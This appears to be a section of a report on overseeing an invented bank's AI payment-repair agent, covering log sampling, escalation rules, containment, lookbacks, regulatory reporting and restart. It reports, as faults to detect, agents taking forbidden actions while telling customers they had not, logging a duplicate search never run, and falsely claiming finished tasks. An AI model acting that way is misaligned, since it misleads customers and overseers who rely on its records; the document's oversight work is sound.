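There is still little research on whether agents stay reliable over time. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. Only 14 dealt with that question, compared with 105 on evaluating agents' behaviour. These counts don't show how good the available methods are.

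A chart of deviations also can't show whether the agent or the payments have changed. To find out, the bank can run the same 200 test payments through the agent every week, again in a system that can't release money. Suppose the agent gets 196 right in one week and 188 a month later, with eight payments going from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go from right to wrong only one time in 256, so the agent or one of its tools has probably changed. If the test results stay the same while reviewers find more deviations in live runs, the payments have probably changed.

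### Errors in one customer group

Suppose 120 of the month's payments come from customers who write addresses in an unusual order, and the agent gets 36 of them wrong. The error rate for these customers is 30%, but the 36 bad runs are only 0.3% of the agent's work, far below a tolerable deviation rate of 2%. A random sample of 300 would include about three of the group's payments and have a 60% chance of including at least one of the 36 errors. A reviewer who found one could easily take it for an isolated mistake.

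If the bank already suspects this group, the fault is easy to find. A random sample of ten of the 120 payments has a 98% chance of including a bad one and takes 100 minutes to read. Knowing which group to suspect is harder, because the bank could divide its customers by country, language, account type and much else. Reading ten payments from each of 50 groups would use up a monthly budget of 500 reviews.

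A program should therefore compare the groups across all 12,000 runs first. It can count how often each group's payments are returned or lead to a complaint, and how often the agent hands the task to a person. Reviewers can then read runs from the groups that stand out.

Small differences between groups are much harder to detect. In Huyut's simulated bank, giving the agent 80 harmless entries of customer history raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%. If live agents behaved the same way, long-standing customers would experience slightly more mistakes. The difference was detectable in the experiment because the agents handled the same cases with and without the history. With separate random samples, a bank would have to read over 6,000 logs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

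### A single large loss

Suppose the agent sends one payment to the wrong account during the month. The chance that the random sample includes this payment is 300 ÷ 12,000, or 2.5%. If the agent misdirects one payment every month for a year, there is a 74% chance that the bank's samples include none of them.

Reviewing every payment above $250,000 would find the mistake if the payment was that large, but only after the money had left.

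To prevent the loss, the bank needs to check the payment before releasing it. A person can approve that particular payment, or software can confirm that the recipient's name matches the account. The bank can also hold large payments to new recipients for a day. Reviewing large payments afterwards is still worthwhile, because it can show whether the approver saw the final details and whether the same fault could affect the next payment.

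### Harm within minutes

Some faults do all their damage before anyone draws the next sample. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million through a fault in its order-routing software. The software was conventional, with no AI agent involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the incident in detail.

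Over the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on its routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held old code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so customer orders with that setting restarted the old function. Because of a change in 2005, it could no longer register when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades and an eventual loss of about $10 million per minute.

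Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any control that could stop the orders. The main monitoring tool showed positions after the trades were made, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

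Knight's regular reviews of its controls didn't help, because they never considered whether the router could malfunction. Sampling past orders wouldn't have helped either. The old code wasn't in use in July, so even a reviewer who read every order from that month would have found no sign of what the code would do in August.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation, or a procedure that made the e-mails part of Knight's system monitoring, could have prevented the loss. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013, *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule*).

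The invented bank could apply the same idea by continuously comparing the payments its agent releases with those in the queue. It could also cap the number and total value of releases per hour. The agent handles about 600 payments a working day, or 75 an hour. A cap of 150 an hour would leave room for busy periods, and an agent stuck in a fast loop would reach it within minutes. The payment system has to enforce the cap automatically, because a warning e-mail could go unread.

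### Patterns across many runs

Suppose a fraudster persuades six customers to pay the same account, and each payment stops because the country code is missing. The agent repairs all six correctly, so each log would pass review. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least two of them is under 1%, and a reviewer would still have to notice that the account numbers matched. A program that searches all runs for accounts paid by several unconnected customers could find the group immediately.

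A similar problem arises when many agents share one platform. Hsu and colleagues warn that an error in a shared template, such as granting too much access, would appear in every agent at once but not in the description of any single agent. Someone therefore has to review the platform's settings as well as the agents' runs.

Harm can also be too small to notice in any one run. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible at the individual level. If the invented agent chose a transfer route that cost $2 more than necessary, few customers would complain and no item on the checklist would fail. Across 11,000 small payments a month, customers would lose $22,000. The bank could find this by comparing average fees before and after it introduced the agent.

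### Actions missing from the log

Reading more logs can't reveal an action that was never logged. Matching the logs against the payment ledger will find unlogged releases, but not unlogged changes to customer records. To find those, the bank can sample 50 changes from the customer database that carry the agent's login and look for each one in the logs. This is harder when different systems hold different parts of the record, which Rao and colleagues list as a common barrier.

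Reviewers can also miss actions if they read an agent's messages instead of its tool calls. In 26% of the violations at Huyut's simulated bank, the agent took a forbidden action and told the customer that it hadn't. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The 26% figure comes from an exploratory analysis by two AI judges, with a human check.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that language models used as judges systematically fail to recognise when an agent falsely claims to have finished a task, and that a small program trained to detect these claims works well enough.

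### Correct steps, wrong outcome

A run can pass every item on the checklist and still end badly. Suppose a supplier has moved from York in England to York in South Africa, but the customer record still has the old country. Following the checklist, the agent consults the record, sets the country code to GB, validates it, screens the corrected details and releases the payment, which goes to the wrong country.

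A reviewer who relies on the same record as the agent will make the same mistake. Something similar probably happened when Huyut had a second copy of the model check each action. The checker reduced violations overall from 9.6% to 6.4% but did not change the results on loan withdrawals, plausibly because it miscounted the days in the same way. A reviewer needs evidence from another source, such as the supplier's latest invoice.

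Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the correct answers for live work are often delayed, costly or unavailable. When a payment is returned, perhaps weeks later, someone should read its log, whether or not it was in the sample. If the run followed every item on the checklist, the bank may need to add one, such as a check on how old the customer record is.

Some misdirected payments never come back because the wrong recipient keeps the money and the customer doesn't notice. The bank can look for these by asking a random sample of customers each month whether their suppliers received the payment. This test is weak unless the sample is large. If 60 customers all confirm that the money arrived, up to about 5% of payments could still be misdirected.

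## Deciding when a finding must be escalated and to whom

When a reviewer finds a deviation, the bank has to decide who else needs to know and how soon. *Escalation* means passing a finding to someone with the authority to stop, restrict or correct the agent. The bank should write down its escalation triggers beforehand so that reviewers don't have to invent a procedure when they find a deviation. Some findings are serious enough to escalate after a single case, while others need to be escalated only when they become more common than usual.

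### Findings that go up after a single case

For the invented bank's payment-repair agent, three kinds of finding require escalation even if they appear in only one case. A reviewer who finds any of them reports it without waiting to finish the sample.

A missed sanctions screening is on the list because the bank may have paid someone the law forbids it to pay. It may also have to tell the authorities by a legal deadline, which the compliance department has to work out.

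If an agent releases $40,000 without approval, the agent has attempted a payment beyond its authority and the payment system has failed to block it. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a set value. A payment that gets past such a control needs attention even if the money went to the right place.

A false record of a completed step is on the escalation list even when the payment is small. In the log marked earlier, the agent wrote "No duplicates found" without searching for any. Staff answering a complaint about that payment would probably read the note and tell the customer that the bank had checked.

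Other agents need different escalation triggers. For an agent that writes to customers, a made-up fee might be one. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC specifically flags false AI statements about fees, rates and account status.

Triggers should be precise enough to test. "The agent released an edited payment with no clear screening result after the last edit" is a better trigger than "serious screening problem", which people can argue about. Before reporting a missed screening, the reviewer should spend a limited time, say 30 minutes, looking for the request in the screening service's own records. If those records are unavailable, the reviewer should escalate the finding as a missed screening.

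When a random sample turns up one case, the population usually contains more. The bank reads 75 of about 3,000 runs a week, so each sampled run represents about 40. A single missed screening in the sample therefore suggests about 40 that week, although the true number could be anywhere from one to about 185. The agent handles 75 payments an hour, so the best estimate is one more unscreened payment every hour until someone acts.

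### Findings that go up when their rate rises

Most deviations are less urgent. Suppose the agent in our example normally skips the search for duplicates in 0.5% of runs, and the bank hasn't yet written the program that could check every log for this. One skipped search in a weekly sample is no reason to call a manager, but the bank would want to know if the rate rose to 5%.

Suppose it escalates whenever a weekly sample of 75 contains two or more missed searches. At the normal rate, the probabilities are:

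- no missed searches: 0.995^75 = 68.66%
- exactly one: 75 × 0.005 × 0.995^74 = 25.88%
- two or more: 100% − 68.66% − 25.88% = 5.46%

The rule therefore gives a false alarm in about 5.5% of weeks, or roughly three times a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of an alarm in the first week is 89%.

This rule is reasonable for one checklist item, but the checklist has ten. If each item has a normal rate of 0.5% and the items are independent, the chance of a week with no false alarms is 0.945^10, or 57%. Managers would get at least one false alarm in about 43% of weeks, and about 28 false alarms a year, and would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. If items tend to fail together, the false alarms fall in fewer weeks, but the yearly total stays the same.

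The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold to three. This sharply cuts false alarms, but the bank misses more real rises. A two-step rule does better by having the reviewer read more runs before escalating. If the first sample contains two or three missed searches, the reviewer checks another 75 runs from the same week and escalates the finding only if two or more of those also lack a search. If the first sample contains four or more, the reviewer escalates immediately, because at the normal rate that would happen only about once in 1,700 weeks.

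| Rule | False alarm for one item, per week | At least one false alarm among ten items | Chance of catching a rise to 5% in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more in 75 | 5.5% | 43% | 89% |
| Three or more in 75 | 0.6% | 6.3% | 73% |
| Two-step rule | 0.4% | 3.5% | 85% |

The second sample takes little time because the reviewer checks only one item. Assuming, for illustration, one minute per log, it takes 75 minutes. With ten items, the bank would need a second sample about every other week.

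The threshold also has to suit the item. If the agent normally gets an item wrong in 2% of runs, a threshold of two would give a false alarm in 44% of weeks. A threshold of five would reduce that to under 2%. These thresholds detect only a change from the usual rate, so the bank should also escalate any item whose usual rate is above the tolerable deviation rate.

For the duplicate search, the best remedy is to write the program. It would check all 3,000 of the week's logs, and about 15 would normally lack a search. If the alarm were set at 27 missed searches, about three standard deviations above normal, the bank would get a false alarm roughly once in 300 weeks. A rise to just 1% would set off the alarm in nearly three weeks out of four, and a rise to 5% would produce about 150 missed searches. The bank would then need sample thresholds mainly for items that require a person's judgement,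 such as whether the evidence supports the chosen country.

A firm can respond to an alarm without stopping the agent. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes thresholds that separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that indicate a significant problem. It suggests more testing and closer monitoring for mild concerns. For worse results, the firm might add human oversight or limit the system to lower-risk work until the concern passes.

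### Skipped steps and failed steps

The bank should count skipped steps and failed steps separately, because different people have to fix them. Suppose the mapping service times out in six of the 75 sampled runs one week, and the agent correctly hands all six payments to a person. The next week nothing times out, but the agent skips the duplicate search twice. The mapping service caused the first week's problem and the agent caused the second week's, but a combined count would fall from six to two and look like an improvement.

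After a failed step, the reviewer should find out what the agent did next:

- If it stopped, the reviewer checks the state in which it left the payment. An agent that stops after editing a payment but before repeating the screening may leave it for a colleague to release by hand, unscreened.
- If it retried, the reviewer checks that it stayed within the limit and, for a release, that it confirmed the first attempt had failed before making a second.
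- If it reported the failure, the reviewer checks that the report was accurate and reached someone.
- If it carried on as though the step had worked, one case is enough to escalate.

JPMorgan Chase's letter to the Financial Stability Board describes similar safe outcomes, in which the agent pauses, returns to a known safe state, hands the task over, or ends it without losing data. Carrying on is worse because later steps can build on the mistake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that early errors compound over every later step in long planning tasks, where nobody can easily check the plan.

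When the agent handles failures properly, the bank can wait until they become more frequent before telling the tool's owner. The agent's owner also needs to know, because every handover adds to someone's queue.

#### Why a harmless outcome doesn't close a skipped step

If the agent skipped the duplicate search, a manager has reason to keep the finding open even if the payment wasn't a duplicate. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that examiners may treat activity outside an AI system's approved purpose as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". A skipped check isn't quite the same as activity outside an approved purpose, but the same reasoning applies.

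Suppose one payment in 200 is a duplicate, which is another invented figure. At the normal rate, the agent misses the search in 60 runs a month, and there is a 74% chance that none of those 60 payments is a duplicate, so most months would pass without harm. If the agent began to miss the search in 5% of runs, or 600 a month, the bank could expect about three double payments a month. When one of these runs ends safely, it is mostly because the payment happened not to be a duplicate.

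Mayer Brown also suggests that a bank and its supplier might limit contractual remedies to material breaches but still require the supplier to report every action outside the agent's authority. The bank could apply a similar rule internally. A harmless outcome may justify a slower response, but the reviewer still records the finding, and it counts towards the rate.

### Severity, deadlines and authority to pause

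The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends choosing an intervention for each type of alert. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review. High-priority ones may require halting the agent until a person has assessed them, and a catastrophic malfunction may require terminating the agent and using a fallback. The recommendation was written for live monitoring, but it also suits findings from a sample.

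This is the invented bank's version:

| Severity | Findings | Person informed | Deadline to respond | Who may pause the agent | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Missed sanctions screening; payment beyond authority | Compliance officer on duty and payments duty manager | One hour | The reviewer or either person informed | Payment system removes the agent's permission to release; chief risk officer gets a call |
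| High | False record of a completed step; agent carried on after a failed step; confirmed rise in skipped steps | Head of payments and head of operational risk | End of the working day | Either person informed | Chief risk officer decides the next morning whether to restrict the agent |
| Moderate | Missed or late review; rise in tool failures that the agent handled | Agent's owner and operational risk; also the tool's owner for tool failures | Two working days | Head of operational risk | Finding becomes high |
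| Low | One skipped duplicate search; minor error in a case note | Agent's owner | Next weekly meeting | Head of operational risk | Finding becomes moderate after four weeks |

The deadlines reflect how much more could go wrong before they pass. If the agent releases about one unscreened payment an hour, a one-hour deadline allows one more and an end-of-day deadline could allow eight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in its summary of the OCC's framework that oversight may be less effective if monitoring leaves people too little time to intervene.

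A finding's severity is separate from the OCC's risk tier, which applies to a whole use of AI. A finding that a tool in Tier 4, the lowest-risk tier, has opened a customer's file is more serious because the bank has probably put the tool in the wrong tier.

The reviewer may pause the agent after a critical finding because looking for a manager takes time. Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, which will delay some payments for an hour. A long pause would be more expensive because staff would have to repair 600 payments a day by hand. At the five or six minutes that BNY's staff needed for a validation, this would take 50 to 60 hours a day, or about seven people. The head of payments therefore has a reason to hesitate before pausing the agent, so someone outside the department also needs the authority to do it.

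Many organisations apparently never decide who may shut down a malfunctioning system that earns revenue. Mondaq's *AI Governance Series, Part 3*, a commentary by lawyers, describes this as a common pitfall among their clients. It gives no figures, but a bank can easily check whether it has the same problem.

The person named in the table also needs the means to act on a finding. At the invented bank, the duty manager needs a login that can suspend the agent, and a deputy with the same access to cover holidays.

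If nobody responds to a critical finding, the system should limit the agent by default rather than send another reminder. At Knight Capital, warning e-mails made no difference. Removing only the agent's permission to release payments would let it keep preparing corrections while people handle the releases.

The bank also shouldn't rely on its ordinary IT incident process to escalate these findings. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that an agent can execute unauthorised transactions without an outage or a break-in. A help desk that checks only whether the system is down would close the ticket without escalating it.

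Reviewers will find cases that the table doesn't cover. The bank can let anyone raise the severity of a finding, but require a written reason from someone outside the agent's team to lower it.

### When the review itself is late

A missed review is a finding because the bank has lost its evidence about that week, and any new fault goes unnoticed for longer. On a chart that shows only deviations, the skipped week looks the same as a perfect week, so the bank should leave a visible gap.

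A partly finished review can be misleading. Suppose reviewers read 60 of the 75 sampled logs and leave the 15 longest, which tend to contain more retries and errors. If one of the 60 has a deviation, the reported rate is 1.7%, but if three of the 15 unread logs also have one, the rate for all 75 is 5.3%. The 60 logs are no longer a random sample, so the reviewers should report how many logs remain unread and why.

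Two missed weeks of review in a row should raise the severity to high, because by then managers can't tell whether the agent is within its tolerable deviation rate. If the cause is a shortage of reviewers, managers can find more staff or reduce the number of payments the agent may release.

### How escalation goes wrong

People with authority sometimes respond to a finding by removing the test that produced it. U.S. Bank did this when it stopped its below-threshold testing instead of lowering the thresholds. Most failures are probably less dramatic, and a bank can find many of them by comparing records it already keeps. JPMorgan Chase recommends looking at patterns of approval, modification, escalation and override. IMDA says nobody should be able to delete the logs of an agent's failures.

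The bank can tell which findings were downgraded if it keeps each finding's first severity as well as its last. If the agent's owner requested most of the downgrades, or they cluster just before deadlines, someone from operational risk should grade those findings again without seeing the earlier grades.

People can also keep a count just below the threshold. Suppose the invented bank escalates at two missed searches, and its records for a year show 20 weeks with none, 32 weeks with exactly one and no week with two or more. If 32 missed searches were spread randomly over 52 weekly samples, six or seven weeks would be expected to have at least two, and the chance of no such week would be less than one in 1,000. Reviewers may stop looking after the first, or someone may relabel the second. The original marks should help to show which.

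An informal fix is harder to spot because everyone involved means well. A reviewer messages the developer, who corrects the agent's instructions that afternoon, and neither records a finding. Nobody then searches for earlier cases or checks that the correction worked. The bank can find these fixes by comparing the agent's change history with its list of findings. A new instruction such as "always search for duplicates before release" is worth asking about if it has no matching finding.

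The average time to close leaves out findings that are still open. If the bank has closed 18 findings in an average of four days and two others have been open for 90 days, the reported average is four days, so managers should also see the age of the oldest open finding. Closing a finding requires evidence. According to Legal 500, the OCC suggests that after an AI error that affects customers, banks may independently verify that they have completed the remedy. Someone other than the person who made the repair should therefore check it.

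Pressure from a reviewer's reporting line may be the hardest problem to see in any single record. If the agent's owner writes the reviewers' appraisals, the reviewers may hesitate to report a finding that would pause the agent. Separating reviewers from developers doesn't fully solve this, because a reviewer can still report to the manager whose targets depend on the agent. To check for this bias, the bank can have operational risk reviewers rate the same logs and compare the severities the two groups assign.

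Seeded errors can test the whole escalation route. Once a quarter, the invented bank could place a missed sanctions screening in the review queue and time each stage until someone with authority to pause the agent responds. One person in compliance should know about the test, so that nobody files a report with the authorities or stops real payments. If the reviewer reports the error in ten minutes but the duty manager doesn't answer until the next day, reading the logs more carefully won't fix the delay.

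## Stopping the agent, finding other affected cases and restarting

Whoever has authority to act on a finding must choose how much of the agent's work to stop. Stopping all of it isn't always best, because customers are waiting for their payments and staff may be unable to take over. The law offers little guidance. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explains what the operator must preserve or when the system may resume.

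Suppose a developer at the invented bank adds a line to the payment-repair agent's instructions, telling it not to repeat checks that a payment has already passed. The developer wants to prevent needless address lookups, but in 5% of runs the agent also skips the repeat sanctions screening. A reviewer finds the first case after a week, by which time the agent has handled 3,000 payments.

### Four ways to contain the fault

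| Measure | Queued payments | Can staff take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore human approval of every release | Agent prepares them, then they wait for an approver | Yes, with about 18 more hours of work a day |
| Remove the permission to release | Agent prepares them, and staff send them | Yes, if enough staff have access to the payment system |
| Return to an earlier version | Agent continues with little delay | They don't need to |
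| Stop the agent | They wait untouched, and half-finished runs need checking | Only with about seven people |

Restoring human approval would add about 550 payments a day to those that people already approve. If each took two minutes, which is an invented figure, this would add about 18 hours of work a day. Approval helps only if the approver can see the fault, so the approval screen should show whether the payment cleared screening after its last edit. Otherwise, people will approve the same unscreened payments that the agent used to release on its own.

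Removing a permission is more reliable than telling the agent to stop using it, since the agent could misapply that instruction too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning and can slow, pause or terminate the agent. But Perez warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. If the agent has already scheduled forty payments for tomorrow, the payment system will still send them unless someone puts them on hold.

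Returning to an earlier version is quick when the bank knows which change caused the fault. When it doesn't, going back can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital, where staff removed the new code from the servers that were working. The earlier version may also be unavailable. The bank can keep its own old instructions, but suppliers retire old models after giving notice (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

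Restoring an earlier version of the agent also can't recover money that has already been sent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that rollback may be impossible after irreversible actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats compensating for changes an agent has already made as part of rollback.

Stopping the agent makes sense when nobody knows the cause or when narrower measures haven't worked. It leaves some payments in the middle of a run, and staff can't tell from the log alone whether the money went out. Jarmak describes a safeguard in which the software records each intended action under a unique identifier before attempting it. If someone releases the payment again with the same identifier, the payment system should return the first result or require a check instead of paying twice.

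Staff also need enough time to do the work. If the bank has only three people for repairs and each payment takes five and a half minutes, they can repair about 260 of the day's 600 payments, and the backlog would pass 1,000 in three days. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs financial firms' computer systems, requires most firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year. This bank could usefully test its plan by repairing payments without the agent for a day.

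In this example, someone should first save the current instructions, settings and queue, because the bank will need them to find the cause. The bank should then remove the release permission within the hour and have staff screen and send the payments. After confirming that the new line caused the fault, it can return to the old instructions.

### The lookback

A *lookback* is a search of past runs for other cases of a fault. It should go back to when the new instructions took effect, which may be days before the first case a reviewer noticed. The bank should also search the week before the change. If the fault appears there too, the new instructions can't fully explain it, and the search has to go further back.

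A program searches the 3,000 runs since the change for payments that the agent edited and released without a clear screening result after the last edit. It finds 150, and the bank screens them again. The bank should use the sanctions lists in force on the day of each payment as well as today's lists, since names are added and removed over time. Suppose 146 are clear at once and four are possible matches. Staff rule out three, but the fourth recipient is on a list, so the compliance department takes over that case.

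The other 2,850 runs have a screening record, but the program may have missed some unscreened payments, for example if the log contains a request that never reached the screening service. Reviewers therefore compare a random 300 of these runs with the service's own records and find no missing screenings. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the 2,850, or about 28 payments, could still be unscreened.

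If the sample had contained even one missing screening, the bank would have had to find out why the program overlooked it, correct the program and search all 3,000 runs again. Fixing only the case in the sample would leave others like it in place.

For a sanctions check, 28 possible cases are too many to accept, but the bank can avoid this by rescreening all 2,850 payments. Screening took about two seconds in the log marked earlier, so a program could finish in about an hour and a half, and staff would deal with only the possible matches. The sample is still useful because it shows on the first day whether the search can be trusted.

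Some faults can't be rechecked automatically. If the agent had been choosing the wrong York, a person would have to read each log, and 2,850 logs at ten minutes each would take 475 hours. The bank might instead read another 300, which would lower the limit to about 14 if none of them showed the fault. Whether to read more would depend on how much one more misdirected payment could cost a customer.

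The bank should also read some of the 150 affected logs in full, because the agent may have applied the new line in its instructions to other checks, such as the search for duplicates. Any other agent with the same line needs its own lookback.

### Finding the cause

The new instructions are the first cause to suspect because the fault began with them, but the supplier might have updated the model on the same day, or the screening service might have changed its format. Jarmak gives an example in which one planning error produces four visible defects, and recommends changing the suspected cause and running the task again to see whether the defects disappear.

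The bank can do this in a test system that can't release money. Suppose it takes 40 of the affected payments and runs each five times under three configurations:

| Instructions | Model | Runs that skipped screening (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| New | Current | 62 of 200 |
| Old | Current | 0 of 200 |
| New | Previous | 57 of 200 |

Going back to the old instructions removes the fault and going back to the previous model doesn't, so the new instructions are the cause. The failure rate with the new instructions is far above 5% because the bank chose payments that had already gone wrong.

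The same method can test other causes. To check a tool, the bank can replay a run, replacing the tool's response with a correct one. To check the data, it can correct the customer record and run the payment again. Faults that cluster in one country or customer group often point to data, while faults that begin in the same minute across many groups point to a change in software.

Sometimes the checklist is wrong. For example, if the payment system had started screening every payment automatically at release, the agent's own request would be unnecessary, and the reviewer would have recorded a deviation on a properly screened payment. Compliance should confirm this in the screening service's records before anyone changes the checklist. The new checklist should apply only from the date of the change, and the old findings should stay on file with an explanation, so that a team can't remove an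 inconvenient finding by rewriting the checklist.

Once the bank has found the line that caused the fault, it still needs to find out why it allowed that line into use. DORA requires firms to test, approve and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. If the developer tested only address lookups, the bank needs to correct this change and test every future change to the instructions more broadly.

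### Correcting records and compensating customers

Staff should correct a record by adding to it, so that a later reader can see both the mistake and the correction. For the 150 unscreened payments, a dated note can state that the original screening came before the edit and give the result of the new screening. If the agent saved a wrong country in a customer's record, staff also have to correct any copies and look for later payments that used the wrong country. DORA requires firms recovering from an incident to reconcile their data so that it matches across systems.

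Customers whose payments passed the second screening have lost nothing, so the bank owes them no compensation for a loss. But suppose the agent sends $8,400 to the wrong York, the transfer costs the customer $25 and the supplier charges a $90 late fee. Returning only the $8,400 would leave the customer $115 worse off, so a fair remedy covers the full $8,515. The bank shouldn't make the customer wait while it tries to recover the money from the wrong recipient.

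The bank should pay everyone the lookback identifies, including customers who haven't complained. Many won't have noticed a small loss, and those who did may not know the agent caused it.

When a supplier runs the agent for a bank, the two firms should agree beforehand who will reverse the agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns this job to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in. That may be the bank, the supplier or both.

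### Reporting to the authorities

Whether a firm must report an agent's error depends on the kind of firm, the harm and sometimes the payment itself, so one finding can fall under several laws or none.

#### The EU's operational-resilience rules

For most firms, DORA covers events that compromise the security of their computer systems. If an insurer's agent miscalculates a claim without a security breach, DORA would probably not cover the error. Banks, payment institutions and electronic-money firms must also consider unplanned events that harm payment data or payment services, whether or not technology was the cause.

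Firms have to report only major incidents. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of the thresholds below. Critical services include financial services that need authorisation. Malicious access to a critical service is enough by itself to make an incident major if the access may cause data losses.

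| Criterion | Threshold | The 150 unscreened payments (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, or over 10% of its average daily transactions by number or value | Depends on how the bank defines the service |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients | Possibly, because of the missed screening |
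| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over two hours of downtime in a critical service | Yes, one week |
| Geography | Impact in at least two EU countries | Possibly |
| Data | Damage that affects business objectives or regulatory compliance | Possibly |
| Cost | Over €100,000 | Probably not |

The first row also includes a 30% threshold for affected financial counterparties and a test for especially important clients. If the service is defined as payment repair, with 600 transactions a day, 150 transactions are 25% of the daily average and cross the transaction threshold. If it is defined as all cross-border payments, with a hypothetical 20,000 a day, 150 are less than 1%. The bank should define the service before an incident gives anyone a reason to prefer the larger daily total.

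An incident's duration runs from when it occurs, even if the firm discovers it later. A weekly or monthly review will therefore often find a fault that has already passed the 24-hour threshold, and the incident then needs to meet only one more threshold.

Whether the unscreened payments count as an incident is debatable. If every payment had arrived on time and passed its second screening, the bank could argue that neither its data nor its services suffered. The real match makes that argument harder to make. The bank's lawyers should decide and record their reasons.

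If they classify the incident as major, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires an initial notification within four hours of classification, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident. If the firm classifies the incident after those 24 hours, it has four hours from classification. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report. Banks get no extra time at weekends for the initial notification or the intermediate report, so a bank that classifies an incident at six on a Friday evening has until ten that night to send the notification.

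The final report has to give the root causes and the costs. Compensation to customers counts towards the €100,000 threshold, and the firm can't subtract money it later recovers. If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, DORA also requires the firm to tell them without undue delay.

Small incidents together count as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause, have occurred at least twice in six months, and have a combined effect that meets the criteria. Most firms must check for this every month. A bank that records only "screening missed", without the cause, can't make this check properly.

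#### The US 36-hour notice

The US rule is narrower. The OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) requires a bank to notify its regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that a notification incident has occurred. The EU's 24-hour limit runs from when the firm becomes aware of the incident.

OCC (2022) says that such incidents generally disrupt or threaten the viability of the bank's operations, prevent customers from reaching their accounts, or affect the stability of the financial sector. The 150 unscreened payments do none of these. An agent that locked thousands of customers out of their accounts could well qualify, even without an attacker.

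#### Sanctions, suspicious activity and the EU AI Act

Sanctions and suspicious-activity laws concern the payment and the people behind it, so they can apply to a single transaction even when the incident is too small for the rules above. The one real match among the 150 could require a report. The other 149 passed a second screening, so they aren't evidence of payments to listed parties. The compliance department has to identify the rules and deadlines in each country involved and decide what staff may tell the customer.

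A lookback can also uncover suspicious activity that the bank should have reported earlier, as one did at U.S. Bank. This is more likely with an agent that handles financial-crime alerts than with one that repairs addresses.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for serious incidents, but only for high-risk systems, which probably don't include the payment-repair agent. A bank with a high-risk agent should agree in advance with its supplier who will assess an incident and who will report it.

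### Conditions for restarting

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its models after a US government directive that cited a way around their safeguards. Perez recounts that the company restored access in stages and redeployed the public model worldwide after training a classifier to block the demonstrated method. The invented bank's restart is a much smaller matter, but it should also depend on evidence that the fix works.

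The agent could also misread the new wording of the faulty line, so the payment system should refuse any release that lacks a clear screening result after the last edit, and a tester should confirm that it does. The bank should also run the 150 affected payments twice each in the test system, along with a few hundred ordinary ones in case the new wording has broken something else.

Hsu and colleagues allow partial retesting after some changes to an agent, but a change to its screening instructions should also lead to a new count of deviations.

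One named person other than the developer or the head of payments should approve the restart. At the invented bank, this is the chief risk officer. The approval lists the exact version of the agent, the test results and any lookback cases still open. If the approver hasn't decided by the planned date, the agent stays restricted.

For the first two days, the agent may release only 60 payments a day, all under $10,000, and a program checks each one before release. If the agent still skips screening in 5% of runs, there is a 95% chance that the program will block at least one unscreened payment on the first day.

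If the bank had stopped the agent completely, it would also have to deal with the backlog. Staff should first remove the payments they have already repaired, so that the agent doesn't pay them again. Jarmak warns that recovery work and new work compete for the same capacity. If 75 new payments arrive each hour and the agent can release at most 150, a backlog of 1,000 would take about 13 working hours to clear once the agent was back at full volume.

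For the first four weeks after the agent returns to full volume, reviewers read 150 random runs a week instead of 75. This takes 50 extra hours in total. The program still checks the screening of every payment.

The bank returns to reviewing 75 runs a week if the agent has released no unscreened payments and reviewers have found deviations in no more than six of the 600 runs. Six would put the upper limit on the deviation rate just under the tolerable 2%. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass this test about 97% of the time. If reviewers find deviations in seven or more runs, the larger sample continues and the chief risk officer decides whether to restrict the agent again. If the agent releases even one unscreened payment at any point, the bank immediately removes its permission to release payments, because the new block would have failed as well.
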